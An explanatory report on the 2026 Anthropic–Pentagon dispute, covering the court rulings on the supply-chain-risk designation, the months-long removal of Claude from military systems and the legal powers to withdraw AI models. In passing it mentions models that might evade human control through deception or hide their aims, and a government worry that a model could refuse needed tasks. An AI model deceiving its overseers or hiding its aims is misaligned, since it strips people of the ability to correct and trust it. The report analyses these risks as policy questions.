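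On due process, Lin applied the "stigma-plus" rule, which gives a person or company constitutional protection when the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal right. The Supreme Court used the rule in 1971 against a law that let officials post notices naming people as excessive drinkers and forbidding others to sell them liquor. Anthropic had lost its reputation as a safe supplier and its right to compete for federal work.

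Lin also relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese technology company, on a public list of "Chinese military companies", and the court held that Hesai should first have had notice and a chance to respond. Lin saw no principled difference between that listing and Anthropic's designation. The government can act before giving notice in an emergency, but she found no emergency here because the Pentagon itself decides when to install a new version of Claude.

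Lin then held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had openly stated its position in a contract negotiation. She wrote that even if she deferred to the Pentagon as much as possible, she could find no articulable reason to suspect the company of planning sabotage.

Lin also concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. The department had produced its analysis one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Its reasons also changed during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates, and the government eventually said that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

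Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, finding that the company had not shown that the president lacked the power to order every agency to stop using its products. She condemned the order because it was retaliatory and came without due process. A president who ordered agencies to drop a model because of a documented safety problem would be in a much better legal position, at least under her reasoning.

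Lin granted permanent relief and refused the government's request for a seven-day delay.

### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

In the second lawsuit, Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8 to suspend Anthropic's exclusion under Section 4713. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces their order.

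The appeals panel compared the harm to each side without deciding who was right about the law. It called Anthropic's a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and weighed this against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. The panel accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but saw no evidence that the company had been afraid to speak during the lawsuit, according to index.vn's *Federal appeals court in Washington DC denies Anthropic request*.

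After the March and April rulings, Anthropic could not work for the Pentagon but could still sell to other agencies, as MeriTalk explained.

The D.C. Circuit agreed to hear the case quickly and held oral argument on May 19. Two days later it asked both sides for more briefs. The Pentagon had meanwhile been reconsidering its determination, and it gave Anthropic an answer by June 4. Anthropic filed a second petition, presumably to challenge that answer, and the court combined it with the first.

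On September 25 the court ruled for the Pentagon on every point. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covered. On due process, he held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest it.

The First Amendment claim failed because the majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. If that is right, the exclusion was not retaliation for speech, since a company has no constitutional right to a government contract on its own terms.

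### What "manipulate" and "deny" mean

Katsas read "manipulate" and "deny" in Section 4713 broadly enough to cover a developer that trains its model to refuse some tasks, whatever the developer's motive. The risk with Claude was that it might refuse to do something the Pentagon needed.

In her dissent, Henderson would have required intentional subversion. That fits her remark at oral argument, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness", reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She also called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026), *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

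The wording gives some support to each side. Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate", which suggests that manipulation can happen without malice. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, which supports Henderson's narrower reading.

The consequences seem to support Henderson's position. Nearly every commercial AI developer, including OpenAI, trains its models to refuse some requests, so on Katsas's reading officials could make the same finding about OpenAI. The duty to consider milder measures would give it little protection, given how leniently the majority applied that duty. In practice, other developers are protected mainly because the Pentagon is happy with them.

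The majority's reading also allows an agency to use Section 4713 to exclude a model because its developer's safety measures make it refuse too much. The agency would find it harder to use the section against a model that refuses too little, unless someone had manipulated that model or could exploit it.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The courts disagree partly because they applied different statutes. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary" that might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, while the D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether "any person" might manipulate a product. Both courts may have read their own statute correctly. Neither has to follow the other, because Lin's California district court is bound by the Ninth Circuit.

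The two courts were also reviewing different government actions. Lin reviewed the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, including the insults that came with them. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Section 4713 exclusion, a narrower and more carefully drafted measure, so it would naturally see less evidence of punishment.

The judges also emphasized different facts about Claude. Lin focused on the two restrictions in dispute, which were purely contractual, while Katsas focused on the limits that Anthropic trains into its models. Both kinds of limit exist, but the talks broke down over the contractual ones, so it is a little odd that the trained ones did so much to justify the exclusion. The government would answer that the dispute showed how strongly Anthropic felt about its principles, and so how far it might go in training them into the next model.

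The due process question differed between the two cases partly because Section 4713 expressly lets an agency act first in urgent cases and hear the supplier afterwards. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, Anthropic had also asked the Pentagon to reconsider and received a decision. Lin was reviewing a designation under a statute that sets out no such hearing, and the government had not convinced her that there was an emergency.

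The two courts seem to contradict each other about motive. Lin concluded that the government was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal to sign the contract clause. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, because he threatened the designation before Amodei's statement and linked it to the clause. Michael's complaints about the press support Lin. So does the government's admission that it would have worried about secret changes whatever the contract said, because the refusal to sign can't be the whole explanation if signing would not have removed the risk.

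Party politics doesn't explain the result very well either. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson. The judges differed more over how closely a court should examine a defense secretary's prediction about risk. The majority thought weighing the dangers of a new technology was Hegseth's job.

### Can a supplier be both indispensable and a risk?

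Anthropic's supporters often say that the government contradicted itself. On February 24 Hegseth suggested using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national defense. Three days later he announced that Anthropic was a threat to national security, but wanted it to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic cited this period in its first motion to the D.C. Circuit because the Pentagon was still using Claude while forbidding its contractors to use it.

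The best reply is that dependence can create the risk. Suppose a hospital buys a vital drug from a single company, which then says it may refuse to supply the drug for certain operations. The hospital is right to worry about the supplier because it can't do without the drug. It might try to force the company to drop its condition, or it might switch to another drug. During a switch, it would want to keep using the old drug until the new one is ready, because stopping suddenly would harm patients.

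On this view, Hegseth was offering two solutions to the same problem. He could use the Defense Production Act, which might have removed Anthropic's restrictions, or the designation, which would remove the company from the military's supply chain. After the April ruling, Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, similarly argued for the government that the military needed full access to Claude "if its technology is integrated into our sensitive systems", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

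This reply works well if the danger is that Claude will refuse to do something or that Anthropic will stop supplying it, but badly if the danger is sabotage. Someone who believed that Anthropic might poison its models would not want to force the company to supply more of them. A signed contract would not have prevented sabotage either, yet Michael was still trying to get one on March 4.

The contradiction therefore weakens the Section 3252 designation more, because that designation required a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Lin used the contradiction as evidence that the Pentagon did not believe its own finding. Under Katsas's reading of Section 4713, the contradiction weakens the exclusion much less, because a risk of denied function is enough.

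The government's later dealings with Anthropic are harder to defend on either view. In April, officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, which the National Security Agency, a part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to deploy. Officials could reasonably reply that a closely supervised cybersecurity tool is safer than a general model in a weapons system, but that distinction suggests the Pentagon could have managed the risk with something milder than a broad exclusion. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain the collaboration.

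### Where the appeals stand

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider its September decision, before either the same three judges or the full court. The company argues that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court cases, the D.C. Circuit's own precedents and Lin's decision. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company warned that American businesses could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

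The Hesai decision is probably Anthropic's most useful precedent on notice, because it came from the same court five weeks before the September ruling. The Pentagon can answer that the law behind the Hesai listing did not include Section 4713's exception for urgent cases. Anthropic would then have to show that its case was not urgent. The six-month phase-out supports that argument, although the government can say it needed to stop new purchases immediately and remove existing software more slowly.

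As of November 2026 the case was still open. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably rehear it, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample and full-court rehearings are rare, but the split panel and the conflict with Lin's ruling make this petition stronger than most.

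In California, the government appealed the March injunction on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August decision probably made the appeal moot, because it replaced the temporary order with permanent relief. The government would need to appeal the August decision as well, and it is unclear whether it has.

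If the full D.C. Circuit adopts Henderson's reading, it will almost certainly overturn the Section 4713 exclusion, because the Pentagon has not shown that Anthropic intended any subversion. If Anthropic wins only on the issue of notice, much less might change. In the Hesai case, the court sent the matter back to the Pentagon and left Hesai on the list in the meantime. The Pentagon could give Anthropic a proper hearing and then exclude it again.

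## How long did it take to remove Claude from military systems?

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude. Hegseth announced the ban on February 27, 2026. By early October the department said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven, Palantir's system for intelligence analysis and targeting. Some civilian agencies cut off Claude on the day of the president's order. Most of them seem to have blocked an optional assistant, whereas the military had built Claude into software it was using in a war.

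### The removal order

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed the removal memo on March 6. It ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at the latest, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the D.C. Circuit's opinion. The affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors also had 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. A senior Pentagon official confirmed that the memo was genuine.

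Only Davies could grant exemptions. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes the memo as allowing them "in rare and extraordinary circumstances". A unit had to show that its work was mission-critical and directly supported national security operations, and that no viable alternative existed. It also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. So the units that depended most on Claude had the best chance of keeping it. It isn't publicly known whether Davies granted any exemptions.

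The deadline moved twice, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found from internal memos.

| Instruction | Date in 2026 | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement | February 27 | August 27 |
| Davies's first memo | March 6 | September 2 |
| Davies's second memo | April 2 | September 29 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to its contractors | July 9 | September 1 |

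Davies's second memo was almost identical to the first, but it restarted the 180 days and omitted the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Judge Lin's injunction against the Section 3252 designation was due to take effect the same day, so the department probably rewrote the order to stop relying on the finding she had blocked.

Passing the instruction down took much of the 180 days. The Air Force issued its own order on May 21, seven weeks after the second memo. Its research laboratory sent contractors the formal notice on July 9, more than halfway through the period, although some had apparently heard earlier. The laboratory asked them to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and to remove the products a month later.

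Even reporting the use of Claude was difficult, because software companies often build on one another's products and a contractor may not know that an application it bought sends requests to Claude. Breaking Defense noted that compiling an accurate inventory can be complex in itself, before anyone starts removing code that a company depends on.

### Use during the war with Iran

The military kept using Claude after the ban, including in its war with Iran. The best public evidence comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. On March 17 he said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products US forces were using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The article paraphrases him, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the Pentagon's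 dependence on a supplier it had just banned.

Claude's role in the war is less certain, because the detailed accounts come from anonymous sources. One source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarize the results faster than a human analyst could. According to Capital Brief, The Washington Post's sources called Claude a key part of the campaign because it was built into Maven, which was helping to identify and rank targets. These accounts are compatible, but neither shows how much any particular strike depended on Claude.

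Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at a Washington think tank, told CBS that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with a human still involved. He was describing AI in general, so his figure doesn't measure Claude's contribution.

Anthropic could not answer this question because it cannot see how the military uses its models. In June, Amodei said the company did not know whether Claude had been used in any way in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He added that such use would not have broken the company's two restrictions.

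Maven also helps explain why removal took so long. It used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to earlier Reuters reporting cited by The Jerusalem Post. Prompts written for one model can work worse on another, so engineers replacing Claude would have had to retest the workflows and probably rewrite some of them.

Some parts of the military were ready to go without Claude sooner than others. On March 20, Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps said the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, citing the department's guidance, according to Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Three days earlier, Stanley had said the forces operating in Iran needed more than a month just to begin removing it. It is unclear how much the Marines had relied on Claude, so this may have been easy to promise.

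### The replacements

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the military's classified networks, Scientific American reported. But in early March, Anthropic was still the only AI company with models running on those networks, according to CBS News. Three months later, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

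Officials announced on August 31 that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The additions gave staff more choice but did not replace Claude in classified work, because GenAI.mil is an unclassified platform.

Emil Michael gave the fullest account of the classified systems. He told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent had moved to other models, that Maven and the rest of Palantir's work had switched "months ago", and that the remainder would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If Stanley's estimate in March was right, the forces in Iran could not have begun to switch before mid-April. Maven's move was therefore probably complete between late spring and midsummer.

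It isn't clear whether Michael's 90 percent is a share of systems, users or tasks, and what remained could be very different in each case. The last 10 percent may have included the hardest cases or only the slowest offices.

Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster" than both. If he is right, the military lost little by switching. But he led the failed negotiations and wrote the case for the designation, so he is not a neutral judge. The Pentagon has not published a comparison of the models on military tasks.

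An anonymous US official gave Vincent a less positive account, saying that people could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the platform to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence that Claude is the better model.

### Access to Anthropic's newer models

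While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials wanted Mythos, the Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let outsiders use the model. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the White House budget office was also preparing rules that would let agencies start using Mythos.

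The National Security Agency (NSA) is the most awkward case because it is part of the Pentagon. In June, Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) described Anthropic's Mythos model as in use there. The public evidence comes from news reports. If they are correct, the department was using Mythos while ordering its staff and contractors to remove Anthropic's products.

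National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued that month, orders agencies to terminate contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. It permits limited waivers for pressing needs, which, like Davies's exemptions, let an agency keep using a banned supplier's model. The memorandum names no company, but Breaking Defense understood the waiver to cover the NSA's use of Mythos.

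The disagreement within the administration continued into the autumn. In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). It is unclear whether the Pentagon's later statement that it had stopped using Anthropic's products covered the NSA.

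Judge Lin treated these dealings as evidence that officials did not believe their own finding. She reasoned that a government that feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation or discussed using Mythos in sensitive work.

The government's lawyers answered that officials would have broken off contract talks after Anthropic's public statements if they had wanted to punish the company for speaking. Lin thought the talks showed the opposite. She believed the government was pursuing a private deal while punishing Anthropic in public, and would probably have signed quietly once it had made its point.

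Her inference is strongest where the contradictory actions came from the same officials. Michael, for example, wrote the case against Anthropic while he was negotiating with it. The White House talks about Mythos are weaker evidence of what the Pentagon believed, since other parts of the government may have disagreed with its assessment. The NSA's reported use is harder to explain that way because the agency answers to the defense secretary.

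### Agencies that stopped at once

The Office of Personnel Management and the General Services Administration cut off Claude on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury took about a week. The Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to take Claude off an internal website so that nobody could see or use it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had even less to do, because it turned down a request to authorize a Claude model on February 28, before the new use began. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, a decision it apparently made before it knew what relied on the model. On March 2 it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

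Homeland Security, which used firewall blocks, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, also acted quickly. Security work does not always make a model hard to remove, so how an agency installed it probably matters more. A firewall can block a service that employees open in a browser, but it does not remove a copy of the model running on the agency's own network or replace software built around that copy.

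These fast cutoffs also had a lower standard to meet, because an agency could say it had stopped using Claude once its employees could no longer open it. The Pentagon was also trying to find the model in its contractors' products and keep the affected systems working in the meantime.

### How urgent was it?

Hegseth had excluded Anthropic under Section 4713's exception for urgent cases, but the removal did not look urgent. The department allowed six months for it, restarted that period in April, and let individual services take weeks to issue short instructions.

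Michael told the California court that the department was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions. Lin saw no emergency and noted that the government never claimed to have found any such intrusions. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had needed to move quickly. Bot Mutiny explains that the court also held that any mistake in skipping advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case to Hegseth and lost.

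The slow timetable fits some of the Pentagon's stated fears better than others. A commander worried that the next version of Claude might refuse orders could reasonably keep the current version until a substitute was ready, because a deployed copy does not change. A commander who expected Anthropic to disable Claude during an operation would have wanted it out of Maven at once, especially during a war.

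The seven months mostly reflect the time it took to replace Claude throughout the department. Shutting it off could have been much faster, because the Pentagon and the companies hosting the model controlled the deployed copies. They could have stopped running those copies in March and accepted the disruption, but they chose to keep Maven's Claude-based functions working while they looked for a replacement. If officials had discovered that Claude was inventing targets, they would have had a much stronger reason to shut it off before finding one.

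### Would another removal take as long?

Conditions in 2026 were favorable for removing Claude. Rival developers wanted the work, and Anthropic offered to help with the transition. The president and the defense secretary publicly demanded the removal, which is more political support than an office with safety concerns about a model could usually expect. The reason for removing Claude did not apply to the substitutes, because their makers had agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

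If researchers found a safety problem that affected every leading model, such as an attack that worked on all of them, replacing Claude with ChatGPT would not solve it. The Pentagon would have to keep using a vulnerable model, limit what the model could do, or return to older software and human analysts. The 2026 removal offers little evidence about how long a return to older software and analysts would take, because the department never had to do without frontier models.

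Other circumstances slowed this removal and might not recur in a future one. US forces were using the software in a war while they were supposed to be replacing it. Lin's injunction probably prompted the second memo, which added almost four weeks to the deadline. The Pentagon also had only one company's models on its classified networks. Michael has called that dependence a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the June memorandum was largely a response to the same problem.

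Several models are already approved for secret work, so the department could probably replace one of them faster. That depends on whether programmers keep their software compatible with more than one model, which takes extra testing and is easy to neglect when a single model works well. Claude had been available on classified systems for little more than a year when Hegseth announced the ban. After five or ten years of use, a model would probably have far more software built around it.

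## Can the US government order a developer to stop offering a model?

No federal statute expressly gives officials a general power to take an AI model off the market because it is unsafe. Ending a government contract or issuing a supply-chain-risk designation does not stop the developer from offering the model to the public. To withdraw a model from everyone, officials would have to persuade the developer or use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would create a direct power, but none had passed by early December 2026.

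### The president's claim

On September 14, 2026, President Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. He was responding to calls for restraint from within the industry. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei had published a plan to pace AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed it. Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

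Trump said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In the longer passage quoted by Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*, he cites no statute. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) mentions two episodes he may have had in mind. One was the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a security risk. The other, a temporary government ban on one of its models, was the only one that affected the public.

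Trump was partly right, because several existing laws apply to AI companies. Criminal law is the least useful of these for getting a model withdrawn. If a company's staff knowingly helped a hacker, prosecutors could charge them, and a plea deal might include limits on a model. But releasing a model that later turns out to be dangerous is not usually a crime.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can get a model deleted or taken out of use. In a 2021 settlement, it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models built with customers' pictures. In 2023, it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Both companies settled, however, and a developer that fought back could delay an order for years. The FTC would also have to show deception, or a substantial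 injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. That legal test fits a chatbot that harms its own users better than a model that helps a stranger attack a water plant.

Export-control law can work much faster. It lets the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, even inside the United States, but gives it no general power over what Americans may use. Still, when Commerce barred foreign nationals from two Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic took the models down for everyone.

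Four days after Trump's post, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) singled out the Defense Production Act, which was due to expire in December. Experts warned that nobody had tested such Cold War tools on frontier models. Similarly, Rozenshtein reports that James Baker, the former military appeals judge, had already found that presidents had barely used the Act's allocations power since the Korean War. Baker also thought the power's broad wording was the sort that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

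### Could the Defense Production Act support a ban?

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain a model. To withdraw one, the government would have to rely on the Act's allocations power, which lets the president control the distribution of goods and services to the extent that national defense seems to require. A Commerce Department directive telling a developer to stop selling access to a model would at least fit the form of an allocation order.

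The government has also used such powers to restrict civilian business. During the Korean War, it rationed aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. In October 1950, the National Production Authority, which ran the controls, barred builders from starting new places of amusement and recreation because defense work needed the materials.

In 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, under wartime powers worded much like those in the 1950 Act. It wanted their equipment for more useful work and hoped their miners would move to copper mines. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe the owners compensation. A developer therefore could not assume that the government would owe it compensation for a temporary shutdown.

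These precedents only partly support an order to withdraw a dangerous model. Officials closed the gold mines to free scarce machinery and labor, not because they thought gold was dangerous. The concern with a dangerous model is that too many people can already use it. Copying software costs almost nothing, so the government can get all the copies it needs without reducing public access.

The difference matters legally because Section 4511(b) requires the president to find that a material is scarce before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. It would be hard for a president to find in good faith that a chatbot is scarce.

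The government might argue that the requirement doesn't cover services or facilities, because it refers only to a "material" while the allocations power covers all three. A model that a developer runs on its own servers looks like a service. Published weights look more like a material, because the Act's definition of that word includes products and related technical information. This reading would make it legally easier to ban a hosted model than an open-weight one. A ban on a hosted model would also be easier to carry out, since a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

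Commerce's own regulation is a further obstacle. Under 15 C.F.R. § 700.30, the department's policy is to use allocations only when priority orders would not secure enough supply or would badly disrupt the economy. The policy also rules out using them to ration goods or services at the retail level, or to make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. A ban on one developer's model would take that model's entire civilian market, and a consumer subscription seems clearly to be a retail service. Commerce could amend the regulation, but it would have to do so during an emergency or else defend an order that broke its own rules.

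Any order must also promote the national defense. The definition of that term includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the government would have a good argument in some cases. If a newly released model let unskilled attackers shut down power stations, withdrawing it would protect infrastructure in the ordinary sense, and the widening of the definition that Grabow criticizes would help the government. The argument would be much weaker for a model that gave teenagers dangerous medical advice. It would also be hard to make for a model that researchers only suspected of hiding its aims, unless they could connect the suspicion to a threat against infrastructure or the military.

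Even if the order had a defense purpose, a court might object that allocating something means distributing it, and that an order giving the model to nobody is a ban. The words "to such extent" partly answer this objection, since an extent can be zero. But the government could avoid most of the difficulty by reserving the model for defense work, because that order would distribute the model and have an obvious defense purpose. The restraint that is easiest to defend under the Act would therefore take a model away from the public and leave it with security agencies.

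Officials could instead target the developer's computing capacity. AI chips are scarce at times, so officials could more easily make a finding of scarcity about chips than about a model. If the Pentagon needed the chips that ran a developer's public service, an allocation order might slow or stop that service, at least until the developer found other chips. The order would be a pretext if the Pentagon did not need the chips. Judge Lin's treatment of the Anthropic designation suggests that some courts would look for a pretext, although others would defer more readily to the government.

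The Commerce Department's August 2026 order on battery scrap is the closest recent example of a restraint, but it kept a scarce material available to American buyers. It offers little guidance on whether the government could order a company to withdraw an abundant product because of what customers might do with it.

The Act therefore looks like a poor basis for a lasting ban. It might still work for a few days, because a developer would probably obey while it challenged the order in court, and few executives would want to keep selling a model that was contributing to blackouts in cities. The main renewal bill in the House would limit Title I to declared emergencies, but that would do little to prevent this use, because a president could declare an emergency over the model itself.

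### What the 2023 order required developers to report

The federal government has used the Defense Production Act on AI developers before, but only to get information. Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, relied on Title VII of the Act, which lets the government require reports and inspect records. By January 2024 the administration was ready to collect companies' safety test results, as Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

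The requirement covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could seriously threaten security, public health or the economy. The order's examples included models that could carry out powerful cyberattacks, evade human control through deception, or make it much easier for non-experts to design biological weapons. Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the requirement applied to models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

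A company developing such a model, or planning to, had to tell the government about:

- its training activities and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company did to meet safety objectives

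Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second or more also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs are less efficient, so a few weeks is more realistic. Together, the two thresholds gave the government a chance to learn about a model before its developer finished training it.

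The order gave officials no power to stop a company from offering a model. A company whose tests showed that its model could help build a pathogen had to report the result, but could then release the model. Officials could have warned the company or tried to use another statute.

Republicans still objected that it went too far. The legal argument was mainly about whether the government was collecting the information for a purpose the Act allows. Title VII lets it collect information to administer the Act and to study whether American industry can support the national defense. Critics could say that a general safety report served neither purpose, particularly when the company had no defense customers. The administration could reply that the military was going to depend on these models and needed to know whether they were secure and reliable. That reply is persuasive for the security of the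 weights but a little strained for some of the other tests. Courts never had to decide the issue.

Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but did not finalize it. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Thirteen months later, his defense secretary threatened Anthropic with Title I, a far more coercive part of the same Act. Rozenshtein notes the irony, since Republicans had strongly criticized the reporting requirement. The episode weakened developers' argument that the Act cannot apply to AI at all.

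### Review before release

In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). The order did not use the Defense Production Act's reporting power. A Republican and a Democratic member of Congress described participation as voluntary in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

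It may have become less voluntary since then. By October the administration had a framework that *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

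A developer could in theory refuse a request that has no statute behind it. But the government buys models, controls exports and has already shut Anthropic out of military work, so refusing might hurt the developer's business. This gives officials influence over whether a model is released. Such requests may well be the most practical way to delay a release, because officials can act on a worrying test result before anyone outside the company depends on the model.

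This approach is weak because it depends so much on the people in office. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticizes the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking and accountability in court. Because the standard is secret, a developer cannot easily prove that it complied, and the public cannot tell whether officials approved a model that failed. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax could also stop asking for reviews, without needing anyone's permission.

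### Three proposals in Congress

The three proposals current in December 2026 would give the government clearer legal power to block dangerous advanced models. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and have advanced models evaluated. They differ in who tests the models and how much a developer must prove before release.

| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what ground | Who would test it |
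|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government, under a system run by the new regulator | The model is dangerous | Independent verification organizations |
| MONITOR Act | The government, by withholding approval | The developer does not have the approval it needs for release | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The commerce secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous, or poses a serious and immediate danger in an emergency | Government evaluators inside the company |

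The FRONTIER Act is the mildest proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan backed the original version in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary with the size of the developer. The bill was partly meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Hashim and colleagues explain that Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place and add no binding federal safety standards. If a regulator could block a dangerous model but had no binding standard for danger, it might have trouble defending its decision, especially against a developer that had passed an independent evaluation.

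Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in what a release carried by Targeted News Service called a major AI safety package. It would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The developer would have to wait while officials weighed the evidence, whereas under an ordinary ban a model stays available until officials act. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill close to a formal version of the administration's existing approach. It is less clear that licensing would help with a fault that appears six months after release, unless the regulator can also suspend an approval.

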